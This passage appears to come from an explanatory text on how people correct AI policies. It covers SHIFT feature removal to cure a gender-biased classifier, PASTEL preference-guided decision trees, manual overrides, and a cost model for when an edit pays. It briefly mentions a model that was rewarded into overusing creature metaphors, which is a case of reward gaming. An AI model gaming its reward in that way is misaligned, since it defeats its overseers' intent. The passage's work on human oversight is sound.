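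The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right by learning gender instead of profession. Its accuracy was only 61.9% on a balanced set of biographies, and 24.4% in the group where it did worst, such as male nurses or female professors.

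Marks and colleagues then used a method called SHIFT to correct it. Software identified 67 features that influenced the classifier's answers, and the researchers examined the text that activated each one. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set all 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
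|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The retraining used the same biased biographies as before, but it helped this time because the classifier could no longer rely on most of the gender-related features. Editing and retraining can therefore work better together than either does alone.

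Human judgment contributed to this result. In a comparison, software used the balanced biographies to choose the 55 features that most affected the classifier's sensitivity to gender. Removing them gave the same overall accuracy but only 62.9% in the worst group, which was lower than the people had achieved without any balanced data. The correction to the pneumonia model also relied on human judgment, because doctors knew something about asthma that the hospital records didn't show.

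SHIFT also avoids the loss of performance that can come from replacing a network with a readable program, as Kohler and colleagues did with INTERPRETER. But a person needs something readable to judge, and when Marks and colleagues tried the same method with the model's individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. The SHIFT experiment used a very small language model, and the researchers had created the bias themselves, so they knew what kind of fault to expect. An overseer without that knowledge might keep a harmful feature or remove a useful one.

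### Choosing between candidate trees

Overseers can also guide a policy without writing any rules. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, present PASTEL, which shows a person two decision trees at a time and asks which one they prefer. PASTEL describes each tree by a few features, such as its reward, its depth, its number of leaves and whether it uses a particular measurement. A tree's value to the user is a weighted sum of these features:

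v = θ₁ · reward + θ₂ · depth + θ₃ · leaves + θ₄ · measurement used

The software estimates the weights from the user's choices, so someone who prefers short trees would have a negative weight for depth. The software then creates new trees by swapping branches between existing ones or changing them at random, keeps those that suit the estimated preferences, and asks the user about some of them.

PASTEL's trees scored 0.99 after 20 questions in the cart-and-pole task and 0.98 after 40 questions in a simple driving game, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best match to the user's preferences. Without new trees, the scores were 0.89 and 0.94. Questions about random pairs of trees worked almost as well as questions the software chose.

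All the users were simulated, and their preferences depended only on the features PASTEL measured. Real people may care about something the software doesn't measure, or change their minds as they see more trees. The results therefore show that the software can recover simple preferences, but not whether people choose safer policies this way.

This approach prevents some editing mistakes, because nobody can mistype a threshold or put a rule in the wrong place. The software also estimates each tree's reward before recommending it. But favoring shorter trees can remove a rare safeguard, just as pruning can. The approach is also poorly suited to fixing one known fault. An overseer who wants to keep the night guard warm would have to hope that one of the candidate trees did so, or ask an engineer to add the guard's comfort to the list of features.

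### What overriding leaves in place

A mistaken override affects only one decision, whereas a bad edit can affect thousands. But an override leaves the fault in the policy, so somebody has to notice it and step in every time. If the fault stops a hospital alert from appearing, staff have no alert to override.

Overriding is a good choice when a fault is rare, easy to see and slow enough for a person to stop. It is also useful while a team works on a permanent fix.

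### When does an edit pay?

To compare these options, it helps to work out when an edit is better than doing nothing. Suppose that:

- L is the harm the existing fault would do if nobody edited the policy.
- s is the probability that the edit removes the fault.
- q is the probability that the edit introduces a new fault.
- N is the harm the new fault would do before somebody found and fixed it.
- d is the probability that checks catch the new fault before release.

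The expected benefit of the edit is sL. The new fault does harm only if it exists and the checks miss it, so the expected harm is q(1 − d)N. The edit pays if:

sL > q(1 − d)N

We can rearrange this to show how harmful the new fault can be, compared with the old one, before the edit stops being worthwhile:

N / L < s / (q(1 − d))

With s = 0.8, q = 0.2 and d = 0.63, the limit is 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.37), or about 11. The edit is worth making if a new fault would do less than about 11 times the harm of the old one. Without checks, d is 0 and the limit falls to 4.

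These inputs are only illustrative, because they don't come from AI policies. The value of q is within the range for incorrect fixes in operating systems, which include failed repairs as well as new faults. The value of d is the share of planted errors that students found when they checked a spreadsheet alone, and s is an assumption. A smaller q makes a large difference:

| Probability of a new fault (q) | Limit on N / L without checks | Limit on N / L when checks catch 63% |
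|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 54 |
| 7% | 11 | 31 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 |

The formula also assumes the team can repair any new fault it catches and still release the edit. If the team abandons the edit instead, the old fault stays. Abandoning such edits lowers the limit from about 11 to 9 when q = 0.2 and d = 0.63, if new faults are equally likely whether or not the edit works.

An edit also has to beat the alternatives. If people can override a fraction r of the bad outputs in time, the edit is better only when:

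(s − r)L > q(1 − d)N

If they catch half, the limit drops from 11 to about 4. If they catch more than 80%, overriding prevents more of the old harm than the edit would, even if the edit never introduces a new fault. These figures leave out the harm people do when they override a correct output, and the cost of having someone watch the system, which may be the main reason to edit it.

### Rare disasters

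N is an average over all the new faults that an edit might introduce, so one rare disaster can dominate it. Suppose that 99 out of 100 new faults are exactly as harmful as the old one, and the remaining one is 1,000 times as harmful. The average is:

N = 0.99 × L + 0.01 × 1,000L ≈ 11L

This is just over the limit, so the edit is no longer worthwhile, even though it would usually make the system safer. About one edit in 1,350 would lead to the disaster. A team could make 300 such edits and have an 80% chance of avoiding the disaster every time, so a good record is weak evidence that the next edit is safe.

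The team can change this result by checking specifically for disastrous faults. If a targeted check, such as formal verification, catches 99% of them and reviewers still catch 63% of the others, the expected harm from new faults falls from about 0.81L to 0.09L, and the edit is clearly worthwhile. For the thermostat, this might mean proving that every edited version still turns on the heating below eight degrees.

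### Urgent fixes

When a fault is doing serious harm every day, L is large, and waiting for a retrained policy may be the worst option. The team still has to decide whether to check the edit before releasing it. If the fault does h units of harm a day and a check takes t days, the delay costs s × h × t in expected benefit. The check prevents q × d × N in expected harm, so it is worth the delay if:

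qdN > sht

With the same inputs as before, a one-day check is worthwhile if a new fault would do more harm than the old one does in about six days. If people can override half of the bad outputs during that day, waiting does half as much harm, and the threshold falls to about three days. A team should therefore limit the immediate damage first, if it can, and use the time to check the edit.

An urgent edit can also be temporary. OpenAI used its instruction against goblins as a stopgap for GPT-5.5, and dealt with the cause by removing the reward for creature metaphors and filtering the training data. If a retrained policy will replace the edited one within weeks, any fault the edit introduces has less time to do damage. But the short timespan doesn't help if the damage is permanent or if someone copies the edit into the new policy.

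### Routine tuning

Routine tuning is different because the policy already works and L is small. Raising the office temperature from 20 to 21 degrees might make a few people slightly more comfortable. But if the overseer accidentally disables the frost protection in the process, one burst pipe could do far more harm than the cool office did.

The chance that a one-line edit introduces a fault is probably lower than the 20% used above. If it is 4% and the checks are the same, the edit is still worth making as long as the new fault would be no more than 54 times as harmful as the old problem. A burst pipe could easily be more harmful than that.

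An edit may also seem to help when it doesn't. In the film review experiment, participants' choices raised the score they could see but didn't improve the classifier on new reviews, so s was close to zero. When an edit has so little benefit, even a small risk is enough to outweigh it.

For routine improvements, it is often better to let software adjust the numbers and test each version, or to collect more data and retrain. If people do edit the policy, they can save several small changes for one release so that one thorough check covers them all. They should still test each change separately, because a combined test can show that something got worse without showing which edit caused it.
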